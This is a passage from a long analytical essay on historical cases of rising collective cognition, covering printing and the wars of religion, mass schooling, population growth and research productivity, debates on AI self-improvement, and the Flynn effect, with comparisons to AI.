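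Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, doubts that distance from Mainz did much to hold printing back. By 1480 there were presses in more than 120 cities across what are now twelve countries, so a town far from Mainz could have found a printer closer to home. Zhao also simulated maps on which an outcome depended only on distance from one random point. Distance from a different random point still seemed to matter in 94% of 100,000 trials, because places that are close together tend to be close to, or far from, the same things. Dittmar's use of only five alternative cities provides some defence against this criticism, but a limited one.

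The 21% estimate is more reliable because it does not depend on Mainz, though it could still reflect some unmeasured advantage of the cities with presses. Most of the effect came from port cities. In other cities, it was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. This pattern fits the explanation based on merchants' manuals, since traders with access to cheap sea transport had the most use for them, but it is weaker evidence that printing made Europeans in general better off.

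### Pamphlets and religious war

The Catholic Church was one of the printers' best early customers. It ordered liturgical books, papal bulls, propaganda for a crusade against the Turks, and indulgences, which were certificates remitting punishment for sin. Martin Luther attacked indulgences in his Ninety-five Theses of 1517, and papal theologians in Rome were examining the theses by January 1518. By 1520 Luther had written 30 publications, which sold over 300,000 copies. His supporters relied on cheap pamphlets of about eight pages, which people read aloud to neighbours who could not read.

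Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, tested whether a press made a city more likely to turn Protestant. In the raw data, cities with presses were if anything less likely to do so. After allowing for population and self-government, he found a positive relationship too weak to distinguish from chance. He then used distance from Mainz, as Dittmar had, and found that a press by 1500 made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530. The effect shrank to 44 points by 1560 and 29 by 1600.

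The large figures therefore depend on the instrument that Zhao criticises. Zhao also found that Luther's pamphlets usually crossed the Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of central Europe, within a year, so a city did not need its own press to hear of them. But this could mean that printing mattered more to the Reformation than Rubin's comparison can detect, because comparing cities cannot measure an effect that reached all of them at once.

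Jan Hus attacked the Church's abuses in Bohemia a century before Luther, and his followers fought a long religious war after the Church had him burned in 1415, so Europeans could have a religious war without printing. But the Hussite movement stayed mostly in and around Bohemia, while Luther's spread across northern Europe within a generation. Printing probably accounts for much of that difference, though nobody can say how much.

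Catholics and Protestants then fought in France from 1562 to 1598, and the Thirty Years War devastated Germany from 1618 to 1648. The two conflicts killed several million people through fighting, hunger and disease. Parts of north-eastern Germany lost as much as 30% of their population, and the output of German presses fell by about 80%. Dittmar argues that economists cannot treat these wars as unrelated to printing, since print was critical to the spread of the Reformation. German cities with early presses grew more slowly between 1500 and 1800 than those without.

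Each step in this chain is less certain than it seems in hindsight. Print probably helped the Reformation succeed, and the Reformation gave the two sides a cause. But rulers also fought over territory and succession, and Catholic France entered the Thirty Years' War on the side of Protestant Sweden. At most, the evidence shows that printing was one important cause of a conflict that also required ambitious princes and a divided empire.

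### Witch-hunting manuals

Print also helped spread a theory of witchcraft. Europeans had believed in witches for centuries but had seldom put them on trial in large numbers. Between 1450 and 1750 courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them. In 1487 the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer published the *Malleus maleficarum*, which described witches as members of a satanic conspiracy and explained to judges how to investigate, torture and convict them. Printers produced fourteen editions by 1520 and another fifteen between 1574 and 1620.

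Among 553 towns and cities in central Europe, those closer to a recent printing of the *Malleus* were more likely to hold their first witch trial. Those close to other recent trials were also more likely to do so, which suggests that magistrates learned from their neighbours as well as from the book. This is a correlation, and printers may have chosen to issue the book where people were already worried about witches. Some trials also came before the book, and bad harvests, weak courts and religious rivalry all played a part. Still, the link between print and killing is fairly direct in this case, because the manual instructed officials to prosecute witches and many of them did.

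Most of its readers were educated. They could compare texts and check references, and they used those skills to refine a false theory. Better access to knowledge does not help much if the most authoritative book on a subject is wrong and the people it accuses cannot reply.

### Revolution and half-literate societies

In 1969 the historian Lawrence Stone pointed out that the English, French and Russian revolutions had all come when between one-third and two-thirds of men could read. The demographer Emmanuel Todd later proposed a more precise threshold, 50% literacy among young men, and applied it to countries such as Iran, where young men reached it in the 1960s and revolution followed in 1979. In Todd's account, sons who can read stop deferring to fathers who cannot, and the loss of authority at home spreads to politics.

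This is the least secure of the links between reading and violence. The mechanism is plausible, but the pattern is weak evidence for it. Judging by signatures, between one-third and two-thirds of Englishmen were literate from about the middle of the seventeenth century to about 1840. Frenchmen entered the same range around 1700 and were still in it at the revolution in 1789. Most countries have some upheaval in a period that long. Sweden also fits the pattern poorly, because the Lutheran church there required people to read, and most Swedes could do so by the middle of the eighteenth century without anything like the French Revolution. Rising literacy also tends to come with growing cities, stronger states and new taxes, any of which can provoke a revolt.

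### Judging the case over a decade and over three centuries

Printing did best on control, but it could hardly have failed there because books have no aims of their own. Whatever power the clergy lost went to other people, such as princes, city councils and readers. On control, the case is therefore evidence only about gains in cognition that people hold. Most Europeans had little say over their future before 1450 and not much more in 1650.

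Printing fails as an example of a peaceful gain in collective cognition, even if it was only one cause of the wars of religion. Its benefits spread slowly. After printers set up presses, skilled workers' wages rose relative to unskilled workers' wages, and most Europeans still could not read a century after Luther. Frenchwomen in the 1780s were about as literate as Frenchmen had been in the 1680s.

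In 1500, printing would have looked like a success. Books were cheap, trade was benefiting, and the Church was placing orders. The decade after 1517 looked very different. In 1525 German peasants printed a list of demands, the Twelve Articles, which went through more than twenty editions in a few months, and the lords who put down their revolt killed tens of thousands of them. Over the three centuries to 1750, readership grew several times over, the price of a book fell to about a sixth of its level before Gutenberg, and Europeans built scientific societies and a periodical press. A forecaster who looks only at the whole period counts those gains and treats the suffering of the generations who lived through the wars as a temporary setback.

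## Mass schooling

Printing made books cheap, but somebody still had to teach people to read them, and few governments before the eighteenth century considered that their responsibility. Prussia was among the first to accept it. In 1763 Frederick II made primary schooling compulsory in the countryside, and in the following century dozens of officials from Europe and the Americas visited Prussian schools to learn how to build their own school systems.

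Most of the world followed slowly. Our World in Data's *Global education* estimates that about 83% of people over 15 had no formal education two centuries ago, compared with 14% today. In 1870 the average adult had spent about half a year in school, according to the website HumanProgress. The average was about four years in Switzerland and the United States, and less than one in Britain and France. Yet most Englishmen could sign their names by then, so many people must have learned at home or in informal schools that left few records. The earliest schooling figures therefore probably understate what people knew.

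For later years, researchers usually rely on the economists Robert Barro and Jong-Wha Lee. Their averages for people aged 15 and over, published on VoxEU, are 3.2 years of schooling in 1950, 5.3 in 1980 and 7.8 in 2010. Their newest update, *Barro-Lee Estimates of Educational Attainment for the Population Aged 15-64* (2021), extends the series to 2015. They had only 96 new census or survey observations for 146 countries, so they projected many of the 2015 figures from earlier years. The UN Development Programme's *Human Development Index and its components* (2025) puts the world average at 8.8 years in 2023. These figures cover different age groups, so small differences between them mean little, but average schooling has clearly risen.

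Between 1950 and 2010, average schooling worldwide rose by just under 0.8 years per decade. Even a sudden reform changes a society slowly, because it reaches only the young. If a country doubled the schooling of its six-year-olds this year, most of them would not start work for more than a decade, and the last workers from the old system would retire about sixty years from now.

Each pupil also takes a long time to teach. A child starting school today can expect 13 years of education on average, and 16.4 in the most developed countries. Rich countries typically spend more than $10,000 a year on each pupil, so 16 years cost more than $160,000, not counting the wages an older student gives up. The millionth pupil costs about as much to teach as the first, whereas a company that has trained an AI model can run more copies cheaply.

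### Why states built schools

Voters did not demand most of the early school systems. In both Europe and Latin America, most children were in primary school before their countries became democracies. Industrialisation doesn't explain the early cases well either, since Prussia started schooling its peasants before it industrialised, and England, which industrialised first, lagged behind the rest of Europe in schooling.

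The political scientist Agustina Paglayan argues in *Education or Indoctrination* (2022) that rulers often turned to schools after a frightening revolt. Reformers had told them for years that schools could teach the poor to obey, but in peacetime the buildings, teachers and inspectors looked too expensive. A revolt made the masses seem more dangerous and repression less reliable. Frederick II approved his first school plans in 1754, after a series of peasant rebellions. He wanted rural children to learn enough religion and morals not to steal or murder, but worried that if they learned too much they would "rush off to the cities and want to become secretaries or clerks".

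To test the idea more widely, Paglayan assembled enrolment records for 40 European and Latin American countries between 1828 and 2015. Of these, 23 had a civil war with usable data before and after it. She tracked enrolment in each of the 23 from ten years before the war began to twenty years after, and compared it with enrolment in countries that had not yet had a civil war. Enrolment in the two groups moved in parallel before the wars and then diverged. In the 12 countries where the war took place under a nondemocratic regime, about 20% of children aged 5 to 14 were in primary school before the war. The war raised that share by an estimated 11.2 percentage points within twenty years. Banking crises had no such effect, so it seems that not just any national emergency would have raised enrolment.

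Paglayan acknowledges that another change at about the same time as the wars could explain the result. This is a serious worry because the key comparison includes only a dozen countries. Enrolment depends on what parents want as well as what governments provide, and it does not measure anyone's motives.

She looked for motives in Chile, where in January 1859 radicals in the mining province of Atacama raised a force that initially outnumbered the government's troops four to one. President Manuel Montt had barely mentioned primary schools in his speeches to Congress in the two previous years. A month after the rebels' defeat, he told Congress that its most urgent task was to create a system of schools that would enlighten the masses by "correcting their bad habits". Bills for a national system had failed in 1843 and 1849, but one passed in 1860. The government then opened new schools disproportionately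 in Atacama. Neighbouring Coquimbo also mined copper and silver, but the government had beaten its rebels easily and did not expand schooling there to a similar degree, which counts against the idea that the schools were meant to train miners. The schools were also poorly suited to placating the rebels, who wanted the Church out of politics, because the new curriculum was heavily Catholic.

The Chilean evidence is fairly convincing about what Montt's government wanted, but it is less clear whether other governments wanted the same. *The Political Origins of Primary Education Systems* (Ansell and Lindvall, 2013) emphasises ideology, political institutions and conflict between churches. The United States is also an awkward case. In Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools*, a reviewer of Paglayan's later book asks whether American schools were indoctrinating children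 or preparing them for democracy. The Cato Institute's *Raised to Obey*, another review, points out that local communities controlled American schools, and that teaching loyalty may be more defensible when it is to a liberal society. But even these critics describe schools that taught children which political order to support, as well as how to read.

### Skill and loyalty from the same teacher

Johann Felbiger, one of Frederick's education reformers, thought that a schoolmaster's most important task was to convince pupils that obedience was right, so that they would obey "even in situations where force is absent". To this end, governments chose the textbooks, checked the morals of prospective teachers and sent inspectors to observe classes. The people who paid for the schools would live among the graduates, so they had a strong reason to care what kind of adults they became.

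AI developers are attempting something similar when they train a model to be both capable and well behaved. But schools had a lot of help from families and villages, which children were already attached to when they started school and went home to every afternoon.

Even with this help, rulers could not count on the result. Paglayan's argument is about why states built schools, and she does not claim that the lessons in obedience worked. France passed its first comprehensive primary school law in 1833, partly to secure the monarchy, but a revolution overthrew the monarchy fifteen years later. Chile had another civil war in 1891, when the first children to enter its new schools were in their thirties. Still, there might have been more revolts without the schools.

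Successful teaching was not always good for peace, either. Other researchers whom Paglayan cites found that wars between states also led to education reforms, as governments tried to prepare soldiers and teach patriotism. Most of the men in the French and German armies of 1914 had been through such schools.

### The race between education and technology

The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz describe the economics of schooling as a race between technology and education. New technology raises the demand for educated workers, and schools raise the supply. The pay gap between educated workers and everyone else widens when demand grows faster than supply and narrows when supply grows faster.

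In *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020) estimated that in the United States, a 10% increase in the supply of college-educated workers, relative to workers with a high-school education, reduces the college wage premium by about 6%. In their model, the premium grows each year by roughly the growth in relative demand minus the growth in relative supply, all divided by 1.62. If relative demand grows by 3% and relative supply by 2%, the premium rises by about 0.6%.

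This fits most of American history quite well. In the nineteenth century, large firms wanted clerks but few young people could go to high school, so clerks' wages rose relative to those of production workers. High schools spread rapidly from about 1910. Americans born in 1951 averaged 13.2 years of education, compared with 7.3 for those born in 1876. In *The Race between Education and Technology*, Goldin and Katz (2007) credit the high schools with much of the narrowing in wage gaps between 1915 and 1980.

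Then progress in education slowed. The relative supply of college workers grew by 3.1% a year between 1939 and 1979, but by only 2.1% a year over the next four decades. College-educated workers earned about one and a half times as much as high-school-educated workers in 1979, and nearly twice as much in 2017. Autor and his co-authors attribute 62% of this reversal to the slowdown in supply. The model works less well after 2000, when most of the growth in wage inequality was among people with similar levels of education, especially college graduates.

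Americans therefore shared the gains from new technology most widely when they were expanding education quickly. This precedent is less encouraging for AI than it first appears, because schooling helped people keep up with new technology, while superhuman AI would be another technology they had to keep up with. AI might also do graduates' work, and a model in which technology mainly raises the demand for graduates would be a poor guide to that outcome.

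### Graduates without jobs

Schooling can also grow faster than the demand for educated workers. South Korea's literacy rate rose from 22% in 1945 to 88% in 1970. By 1960, its law schools were producing about eighteen times as many graduates as the profession could absorb. Persuasion's *There Is No Surplus Elite in America* takes this figure from the political scientist Samuel Huntington. In April 1960, student protests helped bring down the president. Huntington thought such rapid change was more dangerous than the slow spread of education in western Europe, where economies had centuries to absorb the newly literate.

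The Arab world was in a similar position before the uprisings of 2010 and 2011. Of the 20 countries that added the most years of schooling between 1980 and 2010, eight belonged to the Arab League, including Tunisia, Egypt and Libya. But jobs were scarce, particularly for the educated. In *Why was the Arab World Poised for Revolution*, the economists Filipe Campante and Davin Chor argue that this angered people and also gave them less to lose by protesting. Skills that are useful in a job are also useful for organising a demonstration, and an engineer without work gives up much less by spending the day at one.

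They found some support for this in surveys from 40 countries. People with at least some secondary education were most willing to join lawful demonstrations where schooling had risen quickly and unemployment was high. Voting, which takes little effort, showed no such clear pattern. Between 1990 and 2009, countries with more schooling and few jobs were also more likely to change leaders.

How countries changed leaders depended a great deal on their institutions. Outside the Middle East, 19 countries had both large gains in schooling and high unemployment, and 13 of them changed their leader at least once between 2005 and 2009. Most were democracies. In the Middle East, only two of eight such countries changed their leader, and one of those was Iraq, which was emerging from foreign occupation. Campante and Chor suggest that elections gave people an outlet for discontent, which elsewhere built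 up until they protested in the streets. A commentary from the Economic Research Forum describes what followed the Arab uprisings as counter-revolution, civil war and failed states.

Campante and Chor do not claim to have proved that education caused the unrest. The population aged 25 to 39 was also growing, and these governments had many other problems. They also wrote that they would not be shocked by instability in Kazakhstan, an autocracy with the same mix of schooling and unemployment. Unrest there killed more than 200 people in January 2022, though that is only one correct guess. *Explaining Recruitment to Extremism* (2021) summarises research suggesting that education reduces political violence by giving people more to lose and spreading norms of tolerance, but also research in which graduates with poor prospects are easier to recruit.

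Peter Turchin has applied a related idea to rich countries. He uses "elite overproduction" to mean that more people seek elite positions than a society can offer. In 2010 he predicted a decade of growing instability in the United States and western Europe. Unrest there had been declining for decades, but Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, report that American demonstrations and riots then rose about tenfold. He deserves some credit for making the forecast in advance, but it is weak evidence about education because his model doesn't count graduates. It calculates the size of the elite from ordinary workers' wages, assuming that low wages leave a larger surplus and draw more people into the elite.

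Using data on actual elites, Georgescu (2023) found in *The structural-demographic theory revisited* that their incomes had kept rising, whereas the model predicted they would eventually fall. Persuasion's critique adds that Turchin changes his definition of the elite from one period to another, and that only about 5% of recent American graduates were unemployed. The theory has done better elsewhere. *Squeezed from the top* (Muñoz-Rodríguez, Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) used it to explain Chile's unrest in 2019. The case that surplus graduates cause trouble is much stronger for countries that educated people very quickly than for the United States.

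### What made schooling easier to absorb

The benefits of schooling have spread further than those of printing did in its first centuries, but they are still very uneven. Adults average 14.3 years of schooling in Germany and 1.4 in Niger. Down To Earth's *Global out-of-school population climbs to 273 million* reports that, by UNESCO's count, one in six school-age children and young people was out of school in 2024.

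Mass schooling did not lead to violence as directly as the Reformation led to wars, but it helped governments prepare for war, and frustrated graduates probably contributed to uprisings that ended in bloodshed. Its effect on control is harder to judge. Humans inevitably kept power, but many of the rulers who built schools were trying to deny most people a say in how they were governed.

Graduates arrived slowly, which did much to limit the strain. Each year a new cohort left school and joined a workforce trained under the old system, so employers could create jobs and governments could change the curriculum before the whole workforce had been through the new schools. Where the change took a single generation, as in South Korea, employers and governments had much less time to adjust.

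It also mattered that the graduates belonged to the society that had taught them. They had grown up with the language and customs of the people they would work beside, and they had parents to support and children to raise there. This gave them a stake in the place even when they disobeyed its government or wanted to change it. The village boy who ran off to become a clerk, as Frederick feared, was still a Prussian who wanted a better position in Prussia.

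## Population growth and the growing number of researchers

Some of the children who went through the new schools became researchers, and over the same centuries world population grew from about 425 million in 1500 to 5.3 billion in 1990. Extra people need land and food, which are limited, but they also have ideas, which anyone can share. A million farmers can use the same plough design at once, though they can't all share one plough, and inventing the design takes no more work for a million farmers than for ten. Economists call goods like the design nonrival. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, a population twice as large will produce about twice as many inventions, and everyone can benefit from all of them.

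### Kremer's model

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, used this idea to explain a million years of population growth. He combined it with Thomas Malthus's view that technology limits how many people the land can support. His simplest model has four steps:

1. Output is Y = A·p^α·T^(1−α), where A is the level of technology, p is population, T is land and α is between 0 and 1. Land is fixed, so Kremer sets it to 1. Income per person is then A·p^(α−1), which falls as more people crowd onto the same land.
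2. Population grows when income per person is above some level ȳ and shrinks when it is below, so it settles at p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α)). If 1 − α is one-third, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people.
3. Each person is equally likely to invent something, however many others there are. Technology therefore grows at the rate g·p, where g is research productivity per person.
4. Combining these, population grows at the rate g·p/(1−α), which is proportional to population itself.

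When a population doubles, its growth rate doubles too. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, and population reaches infinity after 2,000 years.

Population growth did speed up in roughly this way for most of history. Population grew by about 0.04% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1, by 0.07% a year from then until 1600, and by about 2% a year in the 1960s. The early figures are rough, but Kremer found the same pattern in three other sets of estimates. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extrapolated the curve and calculated that population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Growth instead began to slow about half a century before that date.

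Kremer accounts for the slowdown by assuming that population takes time to adjust. If technology improves faster than families can grow, incomes rise, and richer parents eventually have fewer children. He also points out that the model doesn't predict that populous countries will be rich. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire, but it had the skills and institutions to use technology invented elsewhere.

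### Regions cut off by the sea

Two trends can rise together without either affecting the other, so Kremer compared regions that could not share inventions. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, the sea flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island, leaving them with almost no contact until about 1500. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions, which presumably started with more people, should have advanced further.

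In 1500, larger regions had more advanced technology. The Old World was ahead, followed by the Americas, with the cities and calendars of the Aztecs and Maya, then mainland Australia, whose people were hunters and gatherers, and then Tasmania. Flinders Island came last, since its people had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If size had no effect, the chance of the five regions falling in this order would be 1 in 120.

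Kremer also tried to predict each region's population density. He chose the value of research productivity that made the model match the Old World, then calculated the densities of the other regions.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched by design) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
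| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The prediction for the Americas is about six times too low, but the other two are close. A bigger weakness is that there are only five regions, and the large ones have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate as well as more people. The ranking therefore fits both Kremer's theory and a theory about crops and livestock.

Tasmania is the most debated case because its people seem to have lost technology as well as failed to gain it. According to Kremer, they lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles, all of which mainland Australians had. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians stopped making bone tools.

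In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed an explanation. In his model, learners try to copy the most skilled person they know. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners get lucky and surpass their teacher, and the next generation copies them. Average skill changes each generation by −a + b(0.58 + ln N), where a is how far a typical copy falls short, b is how much copies vary and N is the number of learners. A small group has too few lucky learners to make up for the losses, so its difficult skills decay. Doubling the group adds 0.69b to this change whatever the group's size, so an extra person helps much less in a large group than in a small one, whereas in Kremer's model each extra person helps as much as the last.

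Tasmania is weak evidence that small populations lose skills, though it remains plausible that isolation deprives a society of its neighbours' inventions. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that a simple toolkit suited the way Tasmanians lived, in which case giving up bone tools may have been sensible. Some studies of hunter-gatherers find that toolkits depend on population, while others find that they depend on climate and the risk of going hungry. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued in 2016 that the archaeological evidence does not support the population explanation. Historians also doubt the old claim, which Kremer repeats, that Tasmanians could not make fire. Tasmanians probably invented a simple boat about 4,000 years ago, which does not fit well with a general decline in skills.

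### More researchers for the same growth

Until recently, most inventors had other jobs. As research became a profession, the number of researchers grew much faster than the population, and economists could start to measure what each additional one contributed.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures research effort as the number of highly educated workers that research spending could have hired at their average pay. This measure counts spending on laboratories and equipment as well as people, and gives less weight to less talented researchers if they earn less. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by research effort. If a field grows by 2% a year with 1,000 researchers and still grows by 2% with 2,000, its research productivity has halved.

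"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also measures growth in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, for the United States as a whole. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or about 4.3% a year, while productivity growth has slowed somewhat. Research productivity, the growth produced per unit of research effort, has therefore fallen by a factor of 41. At that rate it halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time to keep growing at the same rate.

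Computer chips are the best-known example. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a growth rate of 35% a year. Sustaining that rate took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. The factor depends on which companies' research is counted, and the most conservative estimate for the industry is 8.

Crops show a similar pattern. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Between 1969 and 2009, research effort on better corn seed rose 23-fold. The productivity of that research fell even more, by a factor of 52, because yield growth also slowed. Cotton is a partial exception, because its research productivity rose slightly if research on pesticides and herbicides is included.

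The decline does not always start immediately. For cancer, the number of years of life saved per 100,000 people associated with each published clinical trial rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, when it was more than 8, then fell to just over 1 by 2006.

Research productivity fell across the whole economy as well as within individual fields. The economy-wide figures include the new fields people open as old ones yield less, as when they moved from steam to electricity to semiconductors, so opening new fields did not prevent the decline. Clancy's review of the debate, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, finds considerable consensus about what the data show.

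There is less agreement about why it happened. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes the explanation in the original paper's title. Bloom and colleagues themselves mention another possibility, that established companies now do more "defensive" research to protect their market position. The cause matters for AI because AI will struggle too if the remaining ideas are harder to find, but might avoid some of the problem if companies and universities have become worse at organising research.

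### How growth stayed steady

To explain how growth could be steady while ideas became harder to find, Bloom and colleagues use a formula from earlier work by one of them, Charles Jones, and others. Let A be productivity, S research effort and c a constant. The growth rate of A is

g_A = c·S / A^β

The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep growth constant forever, and more researchers make it faster. If β is above 0, each advance makes the next one harder. For growth to stay constant, S then has to grow as fast as A^β, and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of A. Writing g_S for the growth rate of research effort, this means g_S = β·g_A, or

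g_A = g_S / β

Dividing the annual fall in US research productivity, about 5.1%, by average productivity growth, about 1.5%, gives a β of 3.4 for the United States. With research effort growing by 4.3% a year, the formula predicts long-run productivity growth of 4.3/3.4, or about 1.3% a year. This is a little below the average so far, which fits with growth having slowed.

For chips, β is only 0.2. Research effort grew by 6.8% a year, which implies growth of 6.8/0.2 = 34% a year, close to the actual 35%. Research productivity in chips fell quickly mainly because companies kept adding researchers. They kept adding them because each advance made the next only slightly harder and better chips were useful almost everywhere.

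The formula also implies that extra researchers affect long-run growth only if their number keeps rising. If the United States doubled its research effort once and then went back to increasing it by 4.3% a year, productivity growth would speed up for a while and then return to 1.3%. Productivity would end up about 23% higher than without the doubling, because 2^(1/3.4) ≈ 1.23.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky on self-improvement

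In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, argued that scientific progress has been roughly linear, even though the number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century and their computers improved exponentially. In a later essay, he said that civilisation, like chip design in Naam's account, already improves itself without exploding. He expected AI to become part of this process without changing its pace much.

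His 2012 essay supports this with a simulation. A field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and a random difficulty. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each makes the most valuable set of discoveries that their limited effort allows. On average, the first researcher contributed 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet describes this as an exponential decline, but in an exponential decline each contribution would be the same fraction of the one before, so the third would have been about 120.

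He then imagined an AI whose discoveries help it make further discoveries faster. Because he assumed that the value of successive discoveries shrinks exponentially, the AI's progress eventually slows towards zero unless its computing resources grow exponentially. If they grow at the right rate, progress is linear. These results follow from his assumption, for which he had no data. He also conceded that progress could be exponential at first if there were enough big discoveries to make, but didn't say how long that might last.

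Whether progress has been linear depends on how one measures it. American life expectancy has risen linearly since 1950, by 1.8 years a decade, while the number of transistors on a chip has grown exponentially. Chollet had scientific understanding in mind, which has no agreed unit. So the history supports the weaker claim that growing inputs have produced steady progress in many fields.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered the later essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He broadly agreed that recent science has advanced at a linear pace, but he blamed human bureaucracies and didn't expect a single AI to have the same trouble. He also thought Chollet defined self-improvement too broadly, because the definition covers any process whose results feed back into it, and such processes run at very different speeds.

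*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, to illustrate how a delay can slow a self-sustaining process. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the neutrons that emerged immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Human civilisation also has a delay, because every new researcher has to grow up and go to school. People have used their discoveries to improve their tools and schools, but they have never been able to use them to enlarge or speed up their own brains.

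Chollet wrote that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but could do no new physical experiments. He guessed that progress might speed up 50-fold. Even if that guess is wrong, it is hard to believe that progress wouldn't speed up at all.

Yudkowsky also argues that human minds combine badly, so the record of adding more of them is weak evidence about what one larger mind could do. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move. The team played far better than its best individual members would have, but Kasparov won. Yudkowsky attributes the loss partly to communication, since people have to explain their thoughts in words and a strong player cannot directly transfer skill to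 a weaker one. But Kasparov was reading his opponents' online discussion during the game, which, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, weakens the evidence considerably.

He sees the same problem in science, where he thinks an extra decade is worth much more than extra scientists. Problems may be getting harder, or discoveries may have to come in sequence, each building on the last, and he considers both explanations, which would also apply to AI. He prefers to blame the way people organise science, such as the tendency of older scientists to resist new ideas until they retire, though he notes that the sociology of science is not his field. Data on research productivity cannot show which explanation is right, because each additional researcher would produce less under all three.

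### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the first explanation is enough. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs, and by the 2000s it led to less than one. Human research has slowed partly because researchers have to master a large body of knowledge, and Thorstad grants that AI would be better at this. But he argues that the easy discoveries run out no matter who does the research, so AI would also be left with the harder ones.

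He adds that the slowest parts of a process limit its overall speed. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest cannot speed up, the whole is only ten times faster. Improving AI requires mines, chip factories and power stations as well as clever designs. Intelligence may also grow more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance. He also cites world population, which seemed to be heading for infinity until it began to level off.

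These are good reasons to doubt that any process will accelerate forever. But Thorstad is arguing against the claim that AI will improve itself until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He says that diminishing returns may not be a serious obstacle to going "a hop, skip or jump" beyond current knowledge. Superhuman AI only has to outdo the best humans, which might not require going further than that. Even under his tenfold limit, a decade of progress would fit into a year.

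### A faster increase in minds

Over the past century, a large, slow increase in the number of researchers produced steady growth. The formula that describes this record can also give a rough idea of what a sudden increase would do. Suppose research effort rose a thousandfold overnight, with β at 3.4 and growth starting from 1.3% a year. In the long run, productivity would be only 7.6 times higher than on its old path, because 1,000^(1/3.4) ≈ 7.6. But it would triple in the first year, which would take about 85 years at the original 1.3% a year.

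This is an illustration rather than a forecast. Bloom and colleagues warn that researchers are more likely to duplicate one another's work when their number doubles in a year than when it grows gradually. Many experiments would also still take as long as before. But the illustration shows that diminishing returns can limit the total progress from a burst of research without making that progress slow.

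The record was steady partly because better technology did not automatically create more researchers over the past century, since richer parents had fewer children. In Kremer's model it did, because better technology fed more people and some of them became inventors. Suppose each 1% rise in A increases research effort by k%. Substituting this into the formula makes the growth rate proportional to A^(k−β), so growth accelerates if k is greater than β. If AI can do research, and better AI makes it cheaper to run more AI researchers, k could be well above its recent value. It is unknown whether k would exceed β, which is 3.4 for the whole economy but only 0.2 for a field like chips.

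### The three standards

Having more minds has brought widespread benefits, but mostly in the last two centuries. In Kremer's simplest model, better technology increases the population but leaves income per person unchanged, which is roughly what happened for most of history. Ordinary people became much better off only when technology grew faster than population. Since then, better crops and medicines have reached billions of people who had no part in inventing them, though poor countries have often waited decades for them.

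The record on violence is worse. Most researchers never worked on weapons, but some made twentieth-century wars far deadlier. The Manhattan Project is one example, and also a rare case of a government increasing research effort on one problem very quickly. It began in 1942, and three years later the United States used the atomic bombs it produced to destroy Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Control looks secure only for humanity as a whole. As with schooling, the new minds mostly belonged to the society that raised them. But Kremer's comparison of isolated regions ends around 1500 because Europeans reached the Americas around then. Over the following centuries, people from the region with the most inhabitants and the most advanced technology conquered much of the others, helped in the Americas by diseases that killed far more people than their weapons did. Britain began to settle Tasmania in 1803,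 and within about thirty years violence and disease had killed most of its Aboriginal people.

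## Rising IQ scores

A society can have more ideas simply because it has more people. Rising IQ scores are the main evidence that the average person also got better at thinking.

An IQ score measures how well someone does on a test compared with other people. The publisher of a new test gives it to a large, representative sample of the population, then sets the sample's average at 100 and its standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Every so often the publisher revises the questions and repeats the process with a new sample. This resets the average to 100, which hides any change between generations.

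James Flynn, a political philosopher in New Zealand, got round this by looking at people who had taken two tests. Suppose a group of children average 100 on a test standardised this year and 106 on one standardised 20 years ago. They outscore the children of 20 years ago by 6 points, a gain of 3 points a decade. In 1984 Flynn combined 73 such American studies and found a gain of nearly 14 points between 1932 and 1978. Others had noticed rising scores since the 1930s but mostly put them down to sampling errors. The rise is now known as the Flynn effect.

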